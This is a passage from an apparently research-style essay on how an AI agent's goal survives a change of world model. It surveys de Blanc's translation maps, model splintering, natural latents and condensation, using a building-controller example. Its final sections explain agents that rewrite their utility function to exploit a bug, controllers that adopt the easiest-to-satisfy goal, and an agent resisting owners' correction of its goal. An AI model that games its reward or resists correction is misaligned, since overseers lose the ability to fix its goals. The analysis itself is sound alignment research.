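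The five models might agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rule never intended, because all of them tended to read rules broadly by default. A rule that every response satisfies would produce no disagreement. Only the formula's penalty keeps the new rule close to the old one, and it counts edited words, which is a crude way to detect a change of meaning. For example, replacing "keep the room warm" with "keep the sensor above 21 degrees" is a small edit that changes the meaning, and interpreters would hardly ever disagree about the new rule.

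### Fruitfulness as shape

Carnap judged a concept's fruitfulness by the number of general statements it supports. Counting them does not work because, as De Benedetto notes, any formal concept yields infinitely many generalizations and truths. A useful count would have to leave out the trivial ones, and Carnap gave no rule for doing so.

As a substitute, De Benedetto asks whether the new concept's region is convex, meaning that any point between two members is also a member. Gärdenfors holds that natural properties have this shape, and De Benedetto argues that a concept resembling our natural ones is a good candidate for being fruitful, much as a product that suits its users is a good candidate for being useful. Because some philosophers think convexity is too demanding, he also defines weaker conditions, one of which requires only that the region be in one piece. He treats simplicity geometrically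 too, by counting the corners of the solid shapes that approximate the concept's regions.

In the zoo, both "piscis" and the old concept pass the convexity test, so the test gives no reason to prefer "piscis". The old concept passes because it covers all the animals from 5 upwards on a scale of time spent in water, and an interval is convex. De Benedetto lists the other advantages of "piscis" separately, such as the additional generalizations it allows and its application to fossils, and says that they are not strictly conceptual. Counting only relations internal to the concepts therefore excludes most of what fruitfulness was supposed to measure.

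### Fruitfulness as the power to answer questions

A quite different measure comes from research on explaining the decisions of AI systems. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, score a text by how well it answers basic questions about a topic, and argue that the score combines similarity, exactness and fruitfulness. They interpret similarity as how much the text covers what needs explaining, exactness as how directly it answers each question, and fruitfulness as its ability to contribute to many different explanations.

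To calculate the score, called the degree of explainability, someone first lists the aspects of the topic that need explaining, such as "angina" and "stroke" for heart disease. A program splits the text into small statements and combines each aspect with a fixed set of questions, such as why, how and when. A language model then estimates how relevant each statement is to each question, and the program discards statements that repeat others. The score is the average of P(a, q) over all aspects and questions, where P(a, q) is the total relevance of the remaining statements to question q about aspect a. A sentence saying that angina happens when part of the heart gets too little oxygen scored 0.29 on a list of six aspects of heart disease. A sentence about having an article accepted by a journal scored 0.

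Sovrano and Vitali tested the measure on a program that approves loans and one that predicts heart disease. When they added an automatic explanation of the decision to the output, the score rose from 0.46 to 1.52 for the loan program and from 0.53 to 1.49 for the heart program. With a different language model the scores were lower, but they rose by similar proportions.

They also used two earlier studies of people. One gave 103 participants a quiz about the loan program after showing them either its standard explanation or a version linked to 58 web pages. The other tested four kinds of explanation of the heart program on 89 university students. In both, people with the extra material did significantly better on the questions that the standard explanation did not answer. The extra material also scored far higher on the measure, with 18.75 against 1.19 for loans and 21.59 against 0.21 for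 heart disease. The studies are weak evidence for the measure because the difference was so extreme. Anyone would expect people to do better on a question if they had access to the answer, and the studies do not show whether a modest increase in the score matters.

The measure also has limited relevance to explication. Sovrano and Vitali treat explaining a thing and explicating a concept as similar enough for Carnap's criteria to fit both, but an explanation can be thorough without replacing any concept. The score assumes the text is correct and rises as the text adds relevant statements. If the controller compared its versions of "warm" by scoring a description of each, the sensor reading could score highest because its manual was the longest.

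### A single score for the trade-off

None of these measures determines how much similarity to give up for a gain in fruitfulness. The closest thing to a formal answer is a model of reflective equilibrium, a method that many philosophers use to justify their views, especially in ethics. In the method, as Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe it in *Reflective equilibrium*, you start with your initial commitments on a subject, try to systematize them in a theory, and adjust the commitments and the theory to each other until they fit.

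Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this into a computer model. Brun, who thought that exact weights for Carnap's criteria would usually be arbitrary, is one of its three authors. If C₀ stands for the agent's initial commitments, C for its current ones and T for its theory, the score has the form

Z = α · Account(C, T) + β · Systematicity(T) + γ · Faithfulness(C, C₀).

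Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. Systematicity measures how much the theory covers with few principles, and faithfulness measures how close the current commitments are to the initial ones. The weights α, β and γ set how much each of these matters. Faithfulness corresponds roughly to Carnap's similarity, and systematicity to a mixture of fruitfulness and simplicity.

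The program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats. According to *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a page from Betz's research group, DebateLab@KIT, the process always reaches a point where nothing changes any more. The result is not necessarily ideal, and the model defines a full equilibrium separately. In simulations, Beisbart and colleagues found that this mutual adjustment can improve an agent's commitments, as supporters of the method had claimed.

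The weights can decide the outcome. Suppose the controller has two theories of "warm", and each fits the commitments it would end up with perfectly. The air temperature theory is very systematic (0.9) but overrules many of the occupants' past judgements (faithfulness 0.5). The comfort theory is less systematic (0.5) but keeps most of those judgements (faithfulness 0.9). With weights of 0.5 for account, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, the air temperature theory wins by 0.91 to 0.79. If the weights for systematicity and faithfulness are swapped, the comfort theory wins by the same margin. These numbers are invented, but the formula does not determine which weights are right. According to the project page *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, the researchers who later implemented the model in Python were still asking how to strike a reasonable balance.

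The outcome also depends on the starting point, because faithfulness compares the commitments with C₀. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and found that a community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria, although every member reached one. This is a problem for a method meant to justify beliefs, since people who follow it correctly may still disagree. For an agent with a goal, some dependence on the starting point is desirable, because the initial commitments connect the result to the owners' wishes. This dependence could also prevent the gradual loss that happened to *syllogismos*, if the agent compared each restatement with the original commitments and not with the previous version.

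An agent in an ontological crisis could not use this model as it stands, because the initial commitments use the vocabulary of the old ontology and the new theory uses that of the new one. Someone would have to state how sentences in the two vocabularies bear on each other before the program could check whether the commitments fit the theory, so the model needs something like a translation map too.

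### What people have to supply

Once people have supplied the inputs, a computer can calculate all of these measures.

| Measure | What it computes | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on cases | Share of old verdicts that the new concept reproduces | Cases, and people to judge them |
| Quasi-isometry | Whether large distances roughly survive | Two spaces, a function between them and limits on the constants |
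| Borderline region | Amount of vagueness before and after | Prototypes and a measure of size |
| Entropy of verdicts | Disagreement between interpreters | Scenarios and a choice of reasonable interpreters |
| Convexity | Whether the concept has no gaps or dents | A space for the new concept |
| Degree of explainability | Relevance of a text to basic questions | A list of aspects to explain |
| Equilibrium score | Weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness | Sentences, their logical relations, initial commitments and weights |

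An AI could produce some of these inputs itself. Language models can invent scenarios, act as interpreters and list aspects, so the entropy measure and the degree of explainability need the least outside help. Other inputs depend on the concept's purpose, which more computing power does not supply.

Research on fairness shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) discusses a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. The bank could make the algorithm fair by approving the same share of applicants from each group, or by equalizing the rate of false positives, which are loans to people who turn out to be unable to repay. Mathematicians have proved that a system can almost never satisfy all the common measures of fairness at once. In simulations the paper cites, equal approval rates often harmed the disadvantaged group,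 because its members received loans they could not afford and then defaulted.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest choosing a metric in two steps. One first picks a conception of fairness that suits the purpose the concept serves in the situation, then breaks it down into measurable parts and justifies the weight given to each. If one picks the philosopher John Rawls's conception, which requires inequalities to benefit the worst off, the simulations support equal false positive rates, since bad loans do the most damage. In medical diagnosis, missed illnesses may be worse, and the same conception would then support a different metric. A machine could do much of the second step, because it depends largely on how much harm each kind of error does. But the argument about the bank starts from Rawls's conception, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the original version defended this choice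 only by appealing to his influence.

The controller's owners are in the same position as the bank. If they want comfort, a program can work out which measurements predict it and how to weight them. If they have not said that they want comfort, the tests that need the least input from them are little help, because the sensor reading has no borderline cases, covers a convex range and leaves interpreters nothing to disagree about. Only a comparison with what the occupants said and did could provide evidence against the sensor reading, and that comparison would have to count each of the two sunny days more heavily than each of the other days.

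## Mathematical methods for carrying a goal into a new world model

The distance test and the equilibrium score both need someone to match the old ontology with the new one before a program can start. Several researchers have tried to calculate this match or prove when one must exist. De Blanc's method is the oldest of these attempts and is small enough to check by hand.

### De Blanc's translation map

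De Blanc's models have a finite number of states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ may have different states, but the agent keeps the same actions and sensors.

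The translation map φ takes a state of the new model and gives a probability for each state of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then a weighted average of the old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t),

where the sum runs over the old states t. Mathematicians call this the composition of *U* with φ. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states must not matter. He also wants φ to be nearly a one-to-one match whenever the models are nearly the same.

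To choose between maps he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

The divergence D is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If a coin always lands heads and Q gives heads a probability of one half, D is 1 bit. If Q gives heads a probability of 0, D is infinite. To compare two tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences between their corresponding columns.

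He also needs a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. A program looks for the pair of maps that minimizes

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The first term tests whether the old model can do the work of the new one. The program takes a new state, translates it into old states with φ, predicts the result of an action with the old model, translates the prediction back with φ⁻¹, and compares it with what the new model predicts. The second term is the same test in the other direction. The last two check that translated states produce the same sensor readings. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in the two sensor terms, which gives the tables incompatible sizes, but the paper's prose describes the version above.)

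### The corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc tried this on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thought the agent should still go to the right end, or perhaps, at a stretch, to the cell beside it.

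He used hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score until none does. This can stop at a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and the program found several. After ten runs, the best map was this one:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
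| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent wanted to be in old cell 4, so the translated utilities are the bottom row, which has 1 for the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent goes to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can sense when it has reached it. The two sensor terms are enough to match the new right end with the old one, whatever happens in between.

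Old cell 2, which the agent cannot distinguish from old cell 3, is a harder test that de Blanc did not try. If the agent's goal had been to stand there, the translated utilities would be the second row of the table (0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0), and the agent would go to new cell 2. That is right if its owner wanted it one step from the left end. But old cell 2 was also two steps from the right end, and that description now fits cell 3, which gets about half the utility. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the four-cell model, so the program cannot determine from either model which one the owner had in mind.

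The map can also predict poorly. An agent that moves right from new cell 2 ends up in new cell 3, but predicting this move through the old model with the printed matrices gives cell 3 a probability of only 0.283 and cell 4 a probability of 0.715. Translating a state into the other ontology and back returns each of the four old cells to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. The middle new cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result. De Blanc's remark that this round trip nearly recovers the original state therefore holds for the old cells but not for the middle new cell.

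De Blanc's requirement that names must not matter creates a further difficulty. An old model may have two states that give the same readings and respond to every action in the same way, such as "the occupants are comfortable" and "the occupants are cold but do not complain". Swapping the two in φ leaves the score unchanged. If the agent's goal was to have comfortable occupants, it now has two translations of that goal with the same score, and one of them makes it pursue cold occupants who do not complain.

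De Blanc said that the method was not computationally tractable for large ontologies. In Carnap's terms, the method measures similarity, in the sense that the old and new concepts should lead to the same predictions. It has no criterion for simplicity or fruitfulness, and it can make concepts less exact. In the old model, every cell either was or was not the second one, but in the new model the middle cell is the second one to degree 0.503.

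### What a finer model leaves undecided

De Blanc's map always returns a number, even for a new state that resembles nothing in the old model. Stuart Armstrong, the AI safety researcher who introduced the term "model splintering", proposed a formalism in which a goal can instead have no settled value.

In Armstrong's formalism a model has three parts: a set F of features, a set E of environments and a probability distribution Q. A feature is a label with a range of possible values, such as the temperature at a given place and time. An environment is a combination of feature values that the model allows. The label means nothing on its own, and the range adds little, since the temperature of a room and the frequency of a beam of light are both positive numbers. Most of a feature's meaning comes from Q. If Q follows the ideal gas law, one feature must vary with pressure and volume as temperature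 does, whatever its label.

A new model with parts F\*, E\* and Q\* refines the old one if a map q sends some of the new environments onto all of the old ones, and the new probabilities, carried back through q, are at least as good as the old ones by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. Physicists refined the ideal gas model when they adopted the van der Waals equation, which treats different gases differently. One old environment, a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure, became a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.

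Now take a reward R, which gives each old environment a number. A reward R\* on the new environments is a refactoring of R if

R\*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that q covers. A refactoring is natural if it also meets some standard of naturalness or simplicity. If there is exactly one natural refactoring, the goal has survived. If there is none, or more than one, the refinement has splintered it.

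The formula allows many refactorings for the building controller. Its old model has two environments, warm with reward 1 and cold with reward 0. Its new model has three features (sensor reading, air temperature and occupant comfort), each high or low, which makes eight environments. Suppose the controller has only ever seen all three high or all three low. Then q covers only those two environments, and the formula doesn't constrain the reward in the other six. If each of the six can have a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2⁶ = 64 refactorings, all of which agree with the old reward wherever it applied. They include rewarding a high sensor reading, rewarding warm air and rewarding comfortable occupants.

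Hanna's strict version of similarity requires agreement in every covered case, and it removes none of the 64 candidates. Simplicity removes most of them but leaves a tie, because each of the three obvious candidates depends on a single feature. Armstrong did not define what makes a refactoring natural, and the rest of Carnap's criteria would have to be part of that definition. An agent could use the formalism to notice that its goal has splintered, whereas an agent with de Blanc's map would not notice.

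### Concepts that every good model must contain

Some concepts may not splinter at all. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for such concepts by comparing two agents, Alice and Bob, who represent their beliefs as probabilities. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that an agent infers but does not observe. Here, Alice can be an agent before it changes its ontology and Bob the same agent afterwards.

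A latent variable Λ is natural over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation is enough by itself to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions for two portions of the gas that are some distance apart and each contain a great many molecules. Redundancy holds because either portion gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Mediation holds because someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one portion by examining those in the other.

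The main theorem assumes that each agent's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that it fully explains how they are connected. Under this assumption, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part holds because all the information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable. If each observation determines Alice's variable, then her variable is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable must determine it too. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant across the two observations.

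This theorem bears on de Blanc's agent, whose goal of keeping a temperature became undefined when its new model had no atoms. If classical physics correctly predicted the readings taken in two parts of the region, and quantum physics accounts for all the correlation between them, then the temperature is a function of something in the quantum model. The agent needs to find only that function, not atoms. The theorem does not supply the function, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

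Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so it matters how much error the result tolerates. Wentworth and Lorell measure error in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits, and redundancy to within ε₂ bits for each observation, then Bob's variable determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In their worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses of that coin. Mediation is exact, because the tosses are independent once the bias is known. Redundancy is off by 0.058 bits, because the two batches can disagree when the coin is nearly fair. The bias therefore determines which side came up more often to within about 0.12 bits.

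Natural latents do not always exist. Two observations have an exact one only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either of them and they are independent given that quantity. Many pairs of things are connected more loosely. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob describe X₁ and X₂ in the same terms and predict them identically. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) gives the readings of scientific instruments as the kind of observation on which agents might agree. Agreement seems a reasonable assumption for a thermometer reading, but much less so for "the occupants are content", which itself depends on an ontology.

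Requiring identical predictions is more awkward, because an agent usually changes its model when the new one predicts better. Quantum and classical physics, for example, give almost the same forecasts for a room thermometer, but not identical ones. Wentworth and Lorell had already raised this weakness in a 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. In the example that readers discussed, 50 bits of evidence, as much as an agent gets from 50 tosses of a fair coin, were enough to turn one set of predictions into the other. Some instability may be good, since a short, decisive experiment can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and scientists should then change their concepts. But losing a concept does more harm to an agent whose goal contains it than to a scientist.

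Another post, *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, partly solves this problem. Suppose a trader averages the forecasts of several models of share prices and finds a variable, such as "market conditions", that is natural for the average. If the variable stays natural when the trader changes the weights of the models, then it is approximately natural for each model separately. It fails this test if one of the models generates random numbers. De Blanc expected an agent to spread its belief over many ontologies. Such an agent could run the same test by varying the probabilities of the ontologies and checking whether the concept in its goal stays natural.

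Natural latents reflect more of Carnap's criteria than de Blanc's score does. Redundancy resembles Österblom's intersubjectivity, because people who examine different parts of the world arrive at the same value. Mediation and redundancy together give a kind of fruitfulness, since a measurement in one place supports predictions about others. Natural latents are also simple in one sense, because any other variable that mediates between the observations must contain at least as much information.

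### Concepts as well-organized notebooks

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with a whole system of concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose label mentions any of them. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk has to carry.

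Suppose that questions about fluids need 20 pages of notes, questions about animal populations need another 30, and both also need the same 10 pages on differential equations. If each subject has one notebook that includes the equations, the clerk must read 70 pages for a visitor who asks about both. If one large notebook holds everything, the clerk must read 60 pages for every visitor. If differential equations have their own notebook, the clerk reads 30 pages for a question about fluids, 40 for one about populations, and 60 for both. This arrangement never takes more reading than either of the others, and sometimes takes less. The shared notebook represents a useful concept that nobody had to name beforehand.

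In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the amount of text is entropy. A condensation is perfect when the clerk never carries more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same questions must approximately correspond. According to *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), this means that there is a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains, and that agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

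It is still unclear whether the theorem applies to interesting cases. Demski points out that for some data no condensation comes close to perfect, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) sets out a stricter definition, almost perfect condensation, under which stronger conclusions should follow. If the concepts in each system bear on clearly different sets of observations, they match one to one between the systems. Otherwise, a small group of concepts in one system determines each concept in the other.

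His main example is a collection of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of a few rolls and the concepts are the biases. He would like less artificial examples, but he expects difficulty with ordinary scenes. One concept might describe the rough shape of a tree and another the position of a branch, but nobody can learn much about the shape of a tree without seeing its branches. The two concepts overlap, and different agents may separate them differently. For an agent with a goal, a one-to-one match would mean the goal had carried over, while a match with a small group of concepts looks a lot like splintering.

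Condensation comes closer than the other methods to Kitcher's version of Carnap's fruitfulness because it rewards concepts that help answer many questions. Keeping the notebooks short is a form of simplicity. But the list of questions comes from outside the theory. Demski prefers to think of the starting variables as "questions of interest to us", and different lists would lead to different notebooks.

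### Finding what plays the old role

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Rescuing the utility function*, a page in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, proposes a default rule rather than an algorithm. If X turns out to consist of Y, Y takes the place of X in the utility function unless there is some special reason against it.

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He argues that physics gives the species no reason to despair that heat doesn't exist, because physics has shown what heat consists of. The idea that only heat that is basic to the universe can be valuable is a separate claim about values, which the species is free to reject. Warm water is still warm, and a person who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after the discovery.

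Consistency alone does not favour the rule, because an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that cares about moving particles. Yudkowsky appeals to the intuitions of someone who is still confused and has to become one or the other. He suggests asking what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the facts and nobody had told you to panic about them. This works for people because they keep their feelings about warmth when their theory of it fails. An artificial agent that cared about warmth only through a term in its utility function has nothing else to consult when its theory fails.

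The default rule is most useful when the old concept was already precise. *Ontology identification* describes an imaginary AI that must make as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. This definition seems precise, but the AI's representation of a carbon atom may change. Suppose its next theory divides carbon into isotopes, which differ in the number of neutrons. All the isotopes form the same bonds, and did so in every diamond the AI has counted, so under the default rule they all still count.

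How to restate a goal is less clear if one word covered several things. Yudkowsky imagines people who had lumped together the heat of a chilli pepper and the heat of a fireplace. They could decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or change their minds about one of them. He does not offer a general way to choose.

In Carnap's terms, the rule requires similarity, in roughly Brun's sense of being able to perform the same function. Yudkowsky also wants the resolution to add little fuss, which is a mild version of simplicity. The rule does not require exactness or fruitfulness, although it benefits from any fruitful science that has found out what X consists of.

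### Does the agent ever leave its old ontology?

Some critics deny that an agent of the kind de Blanc describes would face the problem. If its designers wrote its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function in the same vocabulary, it can only ever believe hypotheses stated in that vocabulary. Evidence multiplies the probability of a hypothesis, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0. The agent therefore never abandons its first ontology. It either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to model its observations in the old terms, and in both cases its utility function stays defined.

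Suppose the agent in the corridor is certain that there are four cells but allows that any move may fail with some small probability. It starts at the left end and moves right four times. It sees neither end three times and then the right end. With four cells, three moves would have been enough, so one move must have failed. The first move succeeded, because it took the agent away from the left end, and so did the fourth, because it brought the agent to the right end. The failure was therefore the second or the third move, with equal probability. If the second failed, the agent was in old cell 2 after two moves, and if the third failed, it was in old cell 3. The corridor really has five cells, and after two moves the agent was in the middle one. So without any translation map, the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the middle cell having been old cell 2, almost exactly de Blanc's 0.503.

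One move fails again on every later crossing. This makes random failure an unlikely explanation, and an agent with a richer prior might conclude that the floor is sticky in the middle. It could then predict its observations perfectly and pursue its goal with confidence, even though the corridor in its model does not exist.

The critics are therefore right that whether an agent has an ontological crisis depends on how it is built, and that some agents will not have one. They also accept that if an agent avoids the crisis, its utility function may no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended. This leaves the designers with a problem that may be harder to notice, because the agent never reports an undefined goal.

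They also argue that an agent has to extend its goal to new situations long before it revises its physics, and that if it does this well, it will very probably continue to do so. The controller makes this doubtful, because any of its three versions of "warm" would have worked well on nearly every day until the sun reached the sensor.

### A good translation of the wrong concept

Even a perfect translation preserves only the agent's original concept. Yudkowsky's example is caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was. Suppose people had also come to believe that caloric was what made warmth good. When the theory failed, they might have looked for the closest thing to caloric in the new physics and chosen electricity. His remedy is to "rewind" to the feelings people had about warmth before they adopted the false theory, and translate those. But he leaves open how far back to go.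 Many of the moral beliefs that people now value most, such as that everyone has rights, also developed partly around beliefs that turned out to be false.

The controller has this problem with each method. For example, de Blanc's program might start with an old model that has two states, warm and cold, where warm always produces a high sensor reading and cold a low one. The new model contains a state in which the sun has heated the sensor but the room is cold. If φ translates that state as "cold", the old model predicts a low reading with certainty, the new model predicts a high one, and the divergence is infinite. The sensor terms are smallest when φ sorts the new states by their readings and ignores the people in the room. The transition terms could favor a different φ, for instance if a sunlit sensor cools faster than a warm room, but they also only compare predictions. De Blanc rejected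 goals defined over percepts, but his score leads to such a goal here.

With natural latents, the result depends on which two observations the designers choose. Let X₁ be the sensor reading and X₂ the reading of a thermometer on the opposite wall. They share roughly the temperature of the air. The warmth of the sunlit sensor can't be recovered from the other wall, so redundancy counts against it. This is an advantage over the tests that the sensor reading passed easily. Now let X₁ be whether one occupant fetches a jumper and X₂ whether another does. These share something closer to how warm the room feels. Both concepts may be natural, and under the theorem either would survive a change of physics. Condensation similarly depends on which questions are asked. Questions about the heating bill would produce a notebook on air temperature, while questions about complaints would produce one on comfort.

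Tolerating error also causes trouble. In the earlier survey, the sensor disagreed with the occupants on two days out of 100, so its reading determines their verdict to within about 0.14 bits. That is close to the 0.12 bits that Wentworth and Lorell's bound allows in the coin example. A standard loose enough to admit the coin would nearly treat the sensor reading and the occupants' verdict as the same concept, because entropy, like a percentage, gives rare days little weight.

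Yudkowsky's rule gives the controller a clear answer only if it already knows what role warmth played. In his illustration, he stipulates that the species wants the outside world to be warm and would not be satisfied with merely feeling warm, so particle motion is the right replacement for warmth. If the species had wanted the feeling, the replacement would have been something in its nervous system, and the discovery about particles would hardly have mattered. The building's owners did not tell their controller which of these they wanted.

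## Why an optimizer prefers the version of its goal that is easiest to satisfy

An agent that restates its goal has to choose an explicatum (the new, more precise definition) and then an action that satisfies it. Past cases and the owners' intentions are relevant to choosing the definition, while physics and the agent's abilities are relevant to choosing the action. A problem arises if the agent's chances of success influence which definition it adopts.

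### A controller that chooses its goal and its action together

Suppose the controller compares its three versions of "warm" with 100 past cases that the occupants have judged. It can heat only the air at the sensor, heat the whole room, or heat for comfort by sending extra heat to the cold window and other places where people shiver. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Sensor reading | Air temperature | Comfort |
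|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases in which the version agrees with the occupants | 96 | 95 | 97 |
| Chance of satisfying it by heating the air at the sensor | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of satisfying it by heating the room | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chance of satisfying it by heating for comfort | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the controller chooses its goal by similarity alone, it adopts comfort. It then compares the probabilities in the last column and heats for comfort, which succeeds with a probability of 0.70. If it can choose goal and action together, it picks the highest probability anywhere in the table, which is 0.99. It adopts the sensor reading as its goal and heats the air at the sensor. Its physics is correct throughout, but the occupants are then comfortable with a probability of only 0.05.

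Few designers would let the prospect of success settle the matter alone, but a small influence is enough. Let the controller score each version by

(1 − w) · similarity + w · attainability,

where attainability is the best chance the controller has with that version: 0.99 for the sensor, 0.80 for air temperature and 0.70 for comfort. With w = 0, comfort leads the sensor by 0.97 to 0.96. The sensor takes the lead as soon as w exceeds 1/30, or about 3%. This is typical of the problem. A version has to agree with nearly all past cases to be a candidate at all, so the candidates differ little in similarity, but they can differ a great deal in attainability.

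Even with w = 0, one changed answer can reverse the result. Suppose that on one of the 100 days the sensor read high, the comfort index was low, and an occupant said she was cold. She later remembers that she had a fever and changes her answer. Comfort drops from 97 cases to 96, the sensor rises from 96 to 97, and similarity now favours the sensor. This correction is honest, but a controller that stood to gain from it would have a reason to ask again only about the days that count against the sensor. The result would then be biased even if every new answer were sincere.

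People sensibly consider feasibility when they set goals, but the controller that adopts comfort already accounts for it by picking the action with the best chance of success. If a 0.70 chance is too low for the owners, they can settle for warm air or buy better windows. Settling for warm air would be a new decision about what to want, and would not show that "warm" had meant the sensor reading all along.

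It is easy to confuse choosing an ontology with choosing an action. The blog post *What's a good ontology?* (2015) suggests evaluating a situation by the values you attach to the concepts it brings into play, choosing the action with the highest expected value, and treating a change of ontology as one such action. This works well when a new concept only improves your predictions. But if your values attach to concepts, a new concept can also change how good a situation looks, and the calculation does not distinguish a better world from a more favorable description of the same one.

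### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Whether an agent will swap its goal for an easier one depends on how it evaluates the swap. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command makes the agent's utility function return 1 whatever happens. An agent that submits the command has a perfect score from then on and only needs to make sure nobody changes the function back.

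They compare three designs. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. If *t* is the present step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, it maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(history up to k),

where the sum runs over all steps k from t onwards. A realistic agent puts its present utility function, uₜ, in place of uₖ₊₁, and correctly predicts how its behaviour will change if it modifies itself. An ignorant agent also uses uₜ, but assumes that it will go on behaving as before whatever it does to itself.

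The hedonistic agent uses the bug to make its utility function return 1 forever. No utility can exceed 1, so this gives the largest possible sum, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The ignorant agent is indifferent to using the bug, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it predicts that, with a constant utility function, it would not try to win at chess.

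The building figures give the same pattern. Suppose that the controller's present goal is comfort and it considers switching to the sensor reading.

| Agent | Utility function it uses | Behaviour it expects after the switch | Value of keeping comfort | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Changed or unchanged | 0.70 | 0.99 or 0.90 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.70 |
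| Realistic | The present one | Changed | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The realistic controller is the best answer to the fear that an optimizer will cheat. It still judges by its old goal, and the easy version would be disastrous by that goal, so it has no motive to adopt it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent starts with the best policy by the realistic standard, every policy it later changes to will also choose the best actions by the original utility function. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each would do, so the result depends on the agent's motives and not on locks or supervision.

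A drawback of this design is that the agent protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose the owners carelessly gave the controller the sensor reading as its goal and now want to change it to comfort. After the change, the controller would heat for comfort, which satisfies the sensor goal with probability 0.90. Keeping the sensor goal would raise that probability to 0.99, so the controller resists the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses this by looking for goals that lead an agent to accept updates. It calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions stay the same when the agent is guaranteed that updates sent through the proper channels will not alter its goal. An agent with such a goal therefore gains nothing by blocking an update.

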